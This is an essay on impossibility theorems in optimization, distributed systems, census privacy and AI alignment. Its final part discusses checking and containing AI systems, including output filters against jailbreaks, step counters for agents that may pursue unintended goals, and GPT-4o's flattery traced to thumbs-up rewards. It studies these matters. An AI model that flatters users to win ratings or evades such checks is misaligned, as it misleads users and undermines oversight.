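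By 2020 the search paper had more than 10,000 citations, and Wolpert wanted to correct a common reading of it. He wrote that the uniform distribution over problems is a tool used in the theorems, not a recommendation. In his view, their main lesson is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. This changed his emphasis more than his position. In 1996 he had already written that he was not claiming all algorithms were equivalent in practice, and in 1997 Wolpert and Macready accepted that the problems people face are certainly not uniform.

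Wolpert still maintains that the world's not being uniform doesn't justify any particular algorithm. He is right on this narrow point. A world in which spam and legitimate emails tended to alternate would not be uniform either, and the contrarian would do better there. Wolpert had also argued that the uniform case is typical, because algorithms again perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives every distribution the same weight, which repeats the original assumption of uniformity, now applied to the distributions themselves. They see no reason why users of an algorithm should have to refute an assumption that Wolpert never justified.

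### Choosing an algorithm for each problem

Wolpert and Macready advised people to build what they know about a problem into the algorithm. One way is to keep several algorithms and choose among them automatically. John Rice (not the Rice of Rice's theorem) described this approach in 1976, before the theorems existed. In his algorithm selection problem, one measures features of a problem and uses them to predict which algorithm will do best.

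An alternative is to run several algorithms side by side. In January 1997, Huberman, Lukose and Hogg compared this to holding a portfolio of investments, which reduces the risk of a very bad result. Suppose one program takes a minute on half of all problems and an hour on the rest, and another does the reverse. Either one alone averages 30.5 minutes. If both share one machine and each runs at half speed, the first answer arrives in two minutes every time.

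The clearest success came in logic. SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and competitions had shown that different solvers were fastest on different formulas. Lin Xu and colleagues gave this as their reason for building SATzilla. It measures features of a formula, such as its number of variables, to predict how long each solver would take, then runs the one with the shortest predicted time. SATzilla won medals at the 2007 SAT Competition.

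The no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to build such a system, because a portfolio is itself an algorithm and, averaged over all possible problems, does no better than any of its members. The search theorem doesn't cover SATzilla, because SAT solvers read the formula instead of just trying assignments, and because SATzilla aims to save running time, which the theorem doesn't measure. Papers on automated selection cite the theorems, but the benchmark results were reason enough to build these tools. In 2020 Wolpert suggested recording how search algorithms perform on real problems and training a model to predict which will do better, much as SATzilla had been doing for over a decade.

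People have also used the theorems to argue that choosing a learning algorithm requires human judgment. Goldblum and colleagues respond by considering a program that tests 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best. They calculate that, with 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error, though their formula actually gives 2.4 points. With 10¹⁶ candidates, the figure would still be only 3.2, because the amount of data required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The calculation doesn't cover new examples from a different source, for which a person who knows the subject may still be needed.

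Wolpert and Macready also warned researchers that testing an algorithm on a few sample problems is of limited use, because the results may not carry over to other problems. More than 20 years later, *Social Algorithms* (2018) reported that almost all comparisons of search algorithms still used only a few algorithms and usually fewer than 100 test problems.

### Wolves, whales and fireflies

The theorems have had a more visible effect on a branch of optimization that takes its ideas from nature. A metaheuristic is a general search method for problems where finding the exact best answer would take too long. Some of the oldest and most successful metaheuristics were inspired by natural processes. In particle swarm optimization, for example, many trial solutions move at once, each drawn toward the best point it has found and the best point the group has found.

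Camacho-Villalón, a critic of the field, estimates that since about 2000, researchers have published hundreds of supposedly new metaheuristics based on animals and other phenomena. *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017) lists some based on processes that don't optimize anything, such as fireworks, exploding mines and the formation of clouds.

Many of these papers cite the search theorem as a reason for adding another algorithm. In the influential 2014 paper that introduced the grey wolf optimizer, for example, Mirjalili, Mirjalili and Lewis explain that no metaheuristic is best for every problem and say that this motivated them to develop a new one. *Social Algorithms* likewise states that the theorem dictates that no single algorithm can be the most efficient for all problems. Xin-She Yang, who had himself introduced the firefly and bat algorithms, writes in *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012)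 that these theorems have important implications for the development of algorithms.

The argument doesn't work because the theorem also applies to the new algorithm, which does no better than trying options at random when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem would support a new algorithm only if its designer could name a class of problems and explain why the algorithm suits them. A description of how wolves hunt doesn't obviously explain this. Some researchers in the field would set the theorems aside altogether, as the title of *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) suggests.

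Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, called the surge in new methods a "tsunami" and warned that it was leading the field away from scientific rigor. He argued that authors were using metaphors to justify designs that they should have explained properly. Critics also complain that authors invent vocabulary to match the metaphor, then compare their algorithm with outdated or badly tuned alternatives on easy problems.

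Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo (2020) later found that the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms repeated ideas from particle swarm optimization in new terms. In the grey wolf optimizer, for instance, the trial solutions move toward the three best ones, which the paper calls the alpha, beta and delta wolves. In *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) broke six popular methods into components and matched these to components of older techniques, mainly particle swarms and evolutionary algorithms. They concluded that the ideas were already well known.

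*Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (2024) reports that many metaphor-based algorithms tend to drift toward the center of the range they search. Many standard test problems have their best solution exactly there, so an algorithm with this bias will find it quickly but do worse once someone moves the solution elsewhere. Good results on these problems therefore don't settle whether the algorithm works well on others. Wolpert and Macready warned about this kind of match between algorithm and test problem, and the papers that report such results often cite their theorem.

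Eight of the critics, including Sörensen, Dorigo and Stützle, published a joint letter (Campelo, Aranha and colleagues). They saw no clear motive for many of the new methods beyond their authors' desire to publish. Two leading journals, *Evolutionary Computation* and *ACM Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization*, now strongly discourage papers based on metaphors. The critics' analyses led to this change, and the theorem played no obvious part.

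Criticism has been slow to change which algorithms people use. In 2010 Dennis Weyland showed that harmony search, an algorithm based on how musicians improvise, was a special case of evolution strategies, a method from the 1960s and 1970s. *Salp Swarm Optimization* (2021) reported that harmony search was still widely used.

### One architecture for text, images and tables

Researchers often cite the learning theorem to argue that each kind of data needs an algorithm designed for it. Until about 2010, most machine learning worked this way. Programs that recognized objects in images often relied on hand-designed measurements of edges, while programs that sorted documents by topic used statistical models of word counts. Neural networks replaced many of these methods, at first with different designs for images and text. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced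 for translation in 2017, has since spread to images, speech and many other kinds of data.

Neural networks took longer to surpass other methods on tabular data. In 2022 Grinsztajn and colleagues found that methods based on decision trees still beat neural networks on medium-sized tables. But by January 2025 TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, was outperforming tuned tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

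The theorem applies to a complete learning procedure, including anything the model learned beforehand, so this history doesn't contradict it. TabPFN was trained on tables generated from assumptions about how real tables arise, with a preference for simple causes, so much of its inductive bias comes from those tables. A language model gets much of its bias from text. Developers matched these models to particular kinds of problems, as Wolpert and Macready advised, but largely through the choice of data. The spread of transformers does undermine the common inference from the theorem that each field needs its own hand-built design.

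Goldblum and colleagues go further and argue that the theorems should play no part in decisions about how to build models. In one experiment, GoogLeNet, a small image network, did better on small collections of images, and a much larger transformer did better on a large one. When they averaged the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, the combination matched the better network in each case. They present this as a single learner for datasets of any size, though one could equally call it a portfolio of two specialists. They also acknowledge that a standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input and fails at some simple problems that require repeating a procedure many times.

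### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 the theorem came up in a public argument between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher about to leave Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. For example, he said, people play chess far worse than computers do. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any practical, finite system to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and so could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory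 and data.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They cite the theorem against any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable. They restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. They propose aiming for AI that can quickly learn to surpass people at any task that matters.

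The energy argument may be sound, but it differs from the theorem, which holds even for an algorithm with unlimited energy and computing power. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with others. Experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that many tasks share patterns, and learning one such task can reduce the effort needed to learn the next.

The theorem also has little bearing on most of the definitions in dispute. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize seven in detail but reject only two of them as infeasible. One of the two, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in all computable environments. But it gives simpler environments more weight, much as Lattimore and Hutter did for labelings, so the theorem's uniform average doesn't apply.

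Hassabis's claim also has a problem, if he meant it literally. A Turing machine can carry out any computation once it has the right program, but learning means finding that program from data. Putnam's argument shows that no computer program can learn to predict every computable sequence, however much time, memory and data it has, because someone can always construct one that contradicts its predictions. People have no practical reason to learn such a sequence, and an AI system that failed only on such sequences would be general enough for almost any purpose.

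## Limits on distributed agreement and on private statistics

People who cited the no-free-lunch theorems seldom changed what they built because of them. Two other impossibility results had a clearer effect, and designers who responded to them often said so. One concerns computers that have to agree with each other, and the other concerns agencies that publish statistics about people.

### Why agreement cannot be guaranteed

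A bank that keeps its accounts on several machines needs them all to agree on whether a transfer went through. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages may take any length of time and one machine may crash. The result holds even if the network delivers every message exactly once, no machine sends false information, and the machines only have to choose between 0 and 1. It also holds if only one machine has to decide eventually, as long as no two decide differently and both values are possible outcomes.

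Agreement is difficult because a machine waiting for a reply cannot distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one. Lynch later found that limited local information of this kind underlies all hundred of the impossibility proofs she surveyed.

The system is undecided while either outcome is still possible. The proof first shows that some starting position is undecided. If the machines' starting values always fixed the outcome, some set of values would lead to 0 and another to 1. Changing the first set into the second one machine at a time, one would reach a point where a single machine's value flips the outcome. But that machine might crash before sending anything. The others would then receive the same messages in both cases and have to reach the same decision, which contradicts the claim that the machine's value flips the outcome.

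The proof then shows that the system can receive any waiting message and still be undecided, if the right messages arrive first. Suppose instead that delivering a certain message to machine P always settled the outcome. There would be two situations, one delivery apart, where that message settled the outcome as 0 in one and 1 in the other. If the delivery that separates them goes to a different machine, the order of the two deliveries makes no difference, so the outcomes can't differ. If it goes to P, suppose P pauses before receiving either message. The other machines must decide without P, because it may have crashed. But P is only slow, and when it resumes, the order in which it receives the two messages could still lead to either outcome, which contradicts the decision already made.

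Repeating this for each machine in turn produces an endless run in which every message arrives, no machine crashes, and none ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision. This is a worst case, since the messages have to keep arriving in exactly the wrong order. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* notes that designers can make the chance of such a run as small as they like.

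### Coins, clocks and timeouts

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result did not rule out practical solutions. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing, or weakening the requirement, for example to reaching a decision with probability 1. They had presented the result at a conference in March 1983, so other researchers had already tried both approaches by the time the paper appeared in a journal.

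In August 1983, Michael Ben-Or published a randomized protocol, dropping the premise that the protocol is deterministic. The paper's abstract begins with the impossibility result. The machines exchange values in rounds, and a machine that doesn't find enough agreement tosses a coin to choose its next value. With three machines, the values all match with probability at least one in four each round, so the chance of no agreement after 20 rounds is at most about 0.3%. With 21 machines, the minimum probability of a match is only about one in a million per round, so later protocols let machines share their coin tosses.

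In work first presented in 1984, Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer changed the premise about timing by assuming that messages would eventually start arriving within a time limit, though nobody knew when. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions, however long the delays, and they reach a decision once messages start arriving within the limit.

Leslie Lamport's Paxos, which he wrote up around 1990, likewise always prevents conflicting decisions but only usually reaches one. A value becomes final when a majority of machines accept it. Before proposing a value, a would-be leader picks a number and asks a majority to ignore any leader with a lower one and to report what they have already accepted. If they report any values, the leader must propose the one with the highest number. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so a new leader always learns of any value that is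 already final and can't overturn it. But two leaders can keep interrupting each other with higher numbers, so that nothing becomes final. Practical versions therefore use timeouts to settle on one leader.

In 2001 Lamport cited Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's result when explaining Paxos. He wrote that the result implies a reliable way to elect a leader must use randomness or real time, but that Paxos avoids conflicting decisions whether or not the election succeeds. Most of the commercial bug-finders lack such a statement from a designer. The theorem did not inspire the whole design, though. Lamport has said that he thought colleagues building a file system called Echo were attempting the impossible, and that he discovered Paxos while trying to prove it.

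Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout designed Raft, published in 2014, to be easier to understand than Paxos. A Raft leader sends regular signals, and a machine that receives none within its timeout, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, starts an election. If all the timeouts were equal, the machines would all start elections at once and split the vote, so each machine picks its timeout at random. In tests with five machines, elections without this randomness took more than ten seconds. Adding 5 milliseconds of randomness reduced the median downtime to 287 milliseconds. A timeout that is too short causes unnecessary elections but never conflicting decisions.

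### The CAP theorem as a slogan

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured a related limit, now called the CAP theorem, and Seth Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002. The letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Consistency means every read returns the latest completed write, and availability means every working machine answers every request. Partition tolerance means both hold even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

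The proof is short. Suppose the link between two data centers fails. A customer then changes a password at one and logs in at the other. The second center has not received the new password, so it must either check the login against the old one or not answer.

Makers of new databases turned this into the slogan "pick two of three" and often used it to justify weak consistency, but the theorem gives no reason for a database to return old data while its network is working. Amazon's Dynamo, a model for many of these products, kept accepting changes to shopping carts during network failures and merged conflicting versions later, which sometimes brought deleted items back. The 2007 Dynamo paper described the conflict between consistency and availability as well known from early work on replicated databases, so Dynamo's designers probably didn't need the CAP theorem to discover it. They also found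 that 99.94% of requests for shopping carts over 24 hours returned exactly one version.

In 2012 Brewer called the slogan misleading. He wrote that partitions are rare, so designers rarely have to give up either consistency or availability, and they can choose differently for different operations. For example, a cash machine that loses contact with its bank can still pay out small amounts.

Google's database Spanner shows how rarely the conflict matters on a very good network. It uses Paxos and gives up availability if a partition forces a choice. Brewer, by then a vice president at Google, reported in 2017 that it was still available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Network problems caused under 8% of its incidents. Google runs its own network with many redundant links, so other companies can't count on the same result. In October 2018 GitHub,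 which hosts software projects, lost a connection on the US East Coast for 43 seconds. The databases on each coast ended up with changes the other coast lacked, and service was degraded for more than 24 hours.

### How published totals reveal individual records

Statistical agencies promise to keep individual answers secret, and for a long time they relied partly on publishing only totals. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency never publishes a figure for a single business. Suppose it publishes these totals instead:

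| Businesses included | Employees |
| --- | --- |
| Both in North Bend | 17 |
| Both in South Bend | 29 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottling companies | 14 |
| The two publicly owned ones (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company) | 21 |

Adding the totals for the breweries and the publicly owned businesses gives 53, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and both South Bend businesses once. Subtracting South Bend's total of 29 leaves 24, so North Bend's brewery has 12 employees. The other three figures follow by subtraction. If the agency had first changed each total at random by up to two, this calculation could be off by as much as three.

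Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that this problem is general. Suppose each person in a database has a secret yes or no, and an attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a yes. If every answer is within E of the truth, the attacker can recover all but at most 4E of the secrets. The attacker looks for any list of secrets that fits every answer to within E. For the group of people whom this list wrongly marks as yes, the true count is zero and the list's count is the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E people. The same limit holds for those wrongly marked as no. With 1,000 people and answers accurate to within 10, the attacker recovers at least 960 secrets correctly.

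That attack needs an answer for every possible group, which is impractical for more than a few dozen people. Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack that needs far fewer answers, but it works only if the errors in those answers are well below the square root of the number of people.

An agency can avoid the theorem by answering fewer questions or answering them less accurately. In 2006 Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy, a way to calculate how much inaccuracy is enough. For any two databases that differ in one person's record, the probability of any output from one must be at most e^ε times its probability from the other. The agency chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. For a single count, random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. The values of ε for separate releases add up, so an agency that divides a total ε of 1 equally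 among 100 counts about the same people needs noise with an average size of 100 in each count.

### The Census Bureau's attack on its own data

An attacker can't choose which groups census tables cover, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular set of tables is unsafe. The US Census Bureau therefore tested its tables from 2010. It had protected them mainly by swapping some households' records between areas, but had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, gave the results in a 2021 court declaration. His team used about 6 billion of those statistics to reconstruct a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each person. The records matched the confidential ones exactly for 46% of the population, and for 71% if ages could be off by a year.

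The team then linked the reconstructed records to commercial data with names and addresses, and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. Abowd estimated that an attacker with better commercial data could identify 179 million.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that the Bureau had not compared its results with guessing. In their simulation, a randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody on the same block about 53% of the time. Also assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would produce matches about 41% of the time, not much below the Bureau's 46%. They concluded that the test had not demonstrated a credible threat.

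This is a strong objection to the headline figure, but guessing a block's most common race works only for people of that race. In 2023 Abowd and colleagues studied people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their block and whose age and sex were unique there. In perfectly reconstructed blocks, they inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. They also found that an attacker could confirm from published data alone that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of blocks. These results answer the claim that the attack was no better than chance, though people can still disagree about how much harm it would do.

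There is good evidence that the theorem influenced the Bureau. Abowd led the adoption of differential privacy, according to NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), and he had called the theorem the "death knell" for traditional ways of publishing detailed data. The Bureau had other reasons too. Its officials cited faster computers and wider access to voter lists, and it had used differential privacy for its commuting maps since 2008.

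The new method added noise to most 2020 figures below the state level. For person records in the redistricting data, the Bureau set ε at 17.14, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 28 million. That guarantee is very weak by itself, so the case for the method depends more on its performance against simulated attacks. Columbia Gorge News reports that the noise also skews population counts, tending to raise rural ones and lower urban ones.

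### The ban on noise in 2026

On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce banned adding noise to any new statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes "coarsening" (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) the preferred alternative and allows agencies to withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) states that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data but does not affect the published 2020 results.

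The order doesn't contradict Dinur and Nissim's theorem, which concerns the size of errors, whatever their cause. Rounding every total in the brewery example to the nearest five would also leave the calculation uncertain by up to three employees, whereas grouping the businesses gave no protection. But rounding lacks differential privacy's guarantee, which holds whatever else an attacker knows. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines points out that banning a tool does not remove the trade-off. An agency that may not add noise has to publish less detail or accept more risk.

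Small places will probably lose the most detail. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from APDU, an association of data users, warns that even county figures may be hard to publish in places such as Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. It adds that critics of the 2020 method are worried too. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that Census Bureau leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any products. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials also conceded the rule would make some data impossible to publish. That month the bureau still had no release date for the one-year results of its 2025 American Community Survey but hoped to publish them later in the year (Census Bureau, 2026).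 It plans to release sample data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

Dwork attributes the ban to politics. She quotes the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, complaining that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship from the census. Federal law already forbids publishing data that identifies a person's answers. The Census Bureau formally announced the 2020 method in December 2018, during Trump's first term, though some critics blame the Biden administration for it.

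### Why designers acted on these theorems

The premises of both theorems were close to real conditions. Ordinary networks don't guarantee a maximum delay, machines crash, and the Bureau had published billions of fairly accurate answers about the same people. By contrast, nobody faces the uniform mix of problems that the no-free-lunch theorems assume.

People could also see the failures. Fischer and colleagues wrote that the protocols then used for database transactions all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", in which one slow machine could stall the rest, and that engineers already believed this was unavoidable. At the Census Bureau, the simulated attack put a theorem about arbitrary questions into practice and showed how many people could be identified.

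Designers soon had alternatives they could build. Ben-Or's protocol appeared five months after the impossibility result for distributed agreement, and differential privacy appeared three years after the one for private statistics. Dwork contributed to the solutions in both fields. Engineers had no comparable replacement for the methods that Hazelrigg criticized using Arrow's theorem.

The census change has proved easier to reverse, perhaps because mistakes are harder to notice. If an agency protects its tables badly, an attacker can reconstruct the records on a private computer, and the agency and the people in the data may never find out. Raft without timeouts, by contrast, would stop at the first leader crash, and users would complain within minutes.

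## Impossibility results about aligning AI systems

Database designers acted on an impossibility theorem partly because its premises matched their networks. Since 2018, researchers have published impossibility results about alignment, the task of making an AI system do what people want. Most of these results adapt an older theorem, and some of their premises fit real AI systems much better than others.

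### Checking a superintelligence for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to machines far more intelligent than people. It shows that no checker can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. A program that runs another program and then does something harmful causes harm exactly when the other program halts, so such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

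The result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will cause harm is an instance of Rice's theorem, so it applies to ordinary software such as spreadsheets as well as to superintelligent machines. It rules out only a checker that works for every program, so people might still be able to check one particular AI system. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on an assumption to extend the result to a single superintelligent machine. They argue that such a machine must be able to run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program.

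The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge rejected this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), because a machine able to run any program need not run every program it comes across. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for a reason. Engineers could build an AI system that never runs arbitrary code. CSER added that even this system might be complex enough to have unforeseen consequences.

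Alfonseca and colleagues also require the control procedure to let every harmless program run. An engineer could drop that requirement and block whatever the checker can't classify, as the Linux verifier does. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, so relying on it would exclude the machines people want for problems such as epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that their theorem doesn't prove. They also accept that an approximate checker is possible, and that its error rate might be very small.

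### Why a fixed network escapes Rice's theorem

A neural network that processes its input once performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, so it always halts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits. It passes each output to a "judge", a program that decides whether the output is acceptable. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply.

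For a fixed network, the real obstacle to checking every input is time. Twenty bits give about a million inputs, which a computer can test quickly, but a prompt of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, a number with 241 digits. A checker can save time by handling whole ranges of inputs at once, much as Astrée does. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a method of this kind on networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no method can check every network quickly. The checker also needs a formal test of whether an output is acceptable, which is much easier to write for "turn away from the other aircraft" than for "be honest".

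Melo and colleagues suggest skipping the check and filtering the outputs instead. The judge inspects each output as the system runs, and a safe stock reply replaces any it rejects. Every output then passes the judge, whatever the network does, but the guarantee depends on the judge being right. They name Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as the closest existing system. Anthropic published these in early 2025 to block harmful outputs when users try to trick its models into giving dangerous help. The classifiers learn what to block from examples, so they come without a proof.

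An agent is harder to check because it runs a language model in a loop and can save notes between rounds. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that a Google language model with unlimited external memory could carry out any computation. Rice's theorem applies to agents like this, so no checker is right about all of them. Melo and colleagues propose adding a step counter that forces the agent to stop. If the agent's inputs are also limited in size, it has only finitely many possible runs.

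Both limits are necessary. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, but this isn't true when inputs can be any length. As the Cedar example showed, a program can halt on every number it receives, and it can still be undecidable whether it ever answers "yes". Melo and colleagues also suggest aiming for around 2⁸⁰ possible states, far fewer than a real computer has. Checking them all at a billion per second would still take 38 million years.

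Melo and colleagues also propose giving the agent an objective in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any reward, so that an agent pursuing this objective does best to stop. But the paper assumes that training may produce an agent that pursues something else, and that agent might not stop. An external counter stops the agent whatever it pursues. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned, since an agent could do harm in its first step and then stop on time.

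Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, draw a different conclusion from undecidability. They argue that because perfect control is impossible, developers should run agents with deliberately different goals that keep one another in check. In ten debates with 1,029 comments, they added participants who argued for provocative positions. Openly available models changed their opinions much more often than proprietary ones. This shows that the open models were easier to influence, but the experiment didn't test whether a variety of opinions prevents harm. Undecidability is also no reason to prefer diverse agents to a filter or a step counter, so the paper mostly uses it as a justification for its proposal.

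### How a reward model combines preferences

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to assign scores that predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which LMArena also uses. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses the same scores for every rater, so it treats disagreement between raters as random error.

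Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A-B-C and the other 40 rank them B-C-A. The table shows how often each answer wins against the others:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40% |

If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, the scores rank answers by their actual wins, as the Borda count does. Here B comes first, and the model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, although 60% actually prefer A. Without C, A would come first, so the choice of answers to compare can change what the chatbot learns.

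In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that preference learning follows the Borda count when raters differ in ways the model can't observe. They proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that a wide range shows where raters disagree.

The Borda result isn't obviously bad in this example, because 40 raters put A last and nobody put B last. A stronger objection is that developers adopted the rule without deliberately choosing it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it an implicit aggregation rule and warns that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the outcome doesn't reflect society's preferences. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), standard RLHF can also give minority groups too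 little weight.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Mishra used results from voting theory to argue that no unique voting rule can align an AI system with everyone through RLHF. As with leaderboards, the result doesn't make all rules equally bad. Mishra recommended requiring developers to disclose their voting rules, which would be a change of claims, and building systems for narrower groups of users.

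Mishra also argued that aligning a system with everyone always violates some user's private ethical preferences. This resembles a theorem Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Suppose Carla and Omar each have an assistant that could tell crude jokes. Carla would rather neither did, but if one must, she would prefer it to be hers, because she can ignore it. Omar would most like Carla's assistant to tell them, then his own, then neither. If Carla decides about her own assistant, "neither" beats "Carla's". If Omar decides about his, "Omar's" beats "neither". But both prefer "Carla's" to "Omar's", which completes a cycle.

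Separate assistants don't remove this conflict. If Carla and Omar each choose their own settings, only Omar's assistant tells the jokes, although both would prefer that only Carla's did. Most people would probably accept this outcome, since they care more about controlling their own assistant than someone else's. Mishra's advice is therefore reasonable, but it works by giving up unanimity.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that people provide only rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Conitzer and colleagues, describes methods that use other information, such as grades, approvals and judgments about statements. Developers could collect these from raters but would have to check that one person's "excellent" means roughly the same as another's.

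In 2024 Ge and colleagues found that reward models can violate even unanimity, scoring answer B above answer A when every rater prefers A. A reward model calculates scores from features that many answers share, and Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of those features. Changing one weight moves many scores at once, so the best overall fit can still misrank A and B. They designed an alternative based on Copeland's rule that avoids this. Developers can also ask only a sample of people about a sample of questions, and in *Representative Social Choice* (2024), Qiu proved theorems like Arrow's for this setting.

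These results have had little visible effect on how companies train models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls some of the links between voting theory and the proposed alternatives "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

Researchers have also tested weaker forms of political neutrality. Dai and Xiao recount that the philosophers John Rawls and Joseph Raz thought complete neutrality was unattainable, but that Raz held neutrality can be a matter of degree. Fisher and colleagues turned this idea into eight techniques for AI models and tested nine models on 7,314 political questions. Refusing to answer scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness. Presenting several reasonable views was fair but risked giving users too much to read.

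### Goals and mistakes can look the same

Raters and users also make mistakes, so their choices don't always show what they want. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an observer can't separate a person's goals from their errors using behavior alone. They called this a no-free-lunch result.

Suppose Nina has cake at lunch on 70% of days and salad on the rest. At least three explanations fit:

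| What Nina wants | How she chooses | How an assistant should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cake | Usually picks what she wants, with some random errors | Order cake |
| Salad | Gives in to temptation on most days | Order salad |
| Neither in particular | Follows a habit | Either will do |

Recording Nina for more days doesn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict 70%. Observing her in new situations doesn't either, because whatever she does can be described as pursuing a goal well, pursuing the opposite goal badly, or following a rule with no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because an accurate account of human weaknesses is much longer than "she always does what she wants".

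The theorem depends on the demanding premise that the observer assumes nothing about how people make mistakes. In practice, an observer might reasonably assume that Nina is telling the truth when she says she regrets the cake. Her behavior alone can't justify this assumption, because her statement is itself behavior. The result is therefore a good reason to state such assumptions, but it doesn't show that learning what people want is impossible.

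Bradley–Terry reward models already contain an assumption of this kind, that raters usually prefer the better answer and otherwise err at random. The assumption fails when raters share a bias, such as a liking for flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable. OpenAI said one likely cause was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings don't distinguish answers users liked because they were good from answers they liked because they were flattering, so a reward model trained on them can't either.

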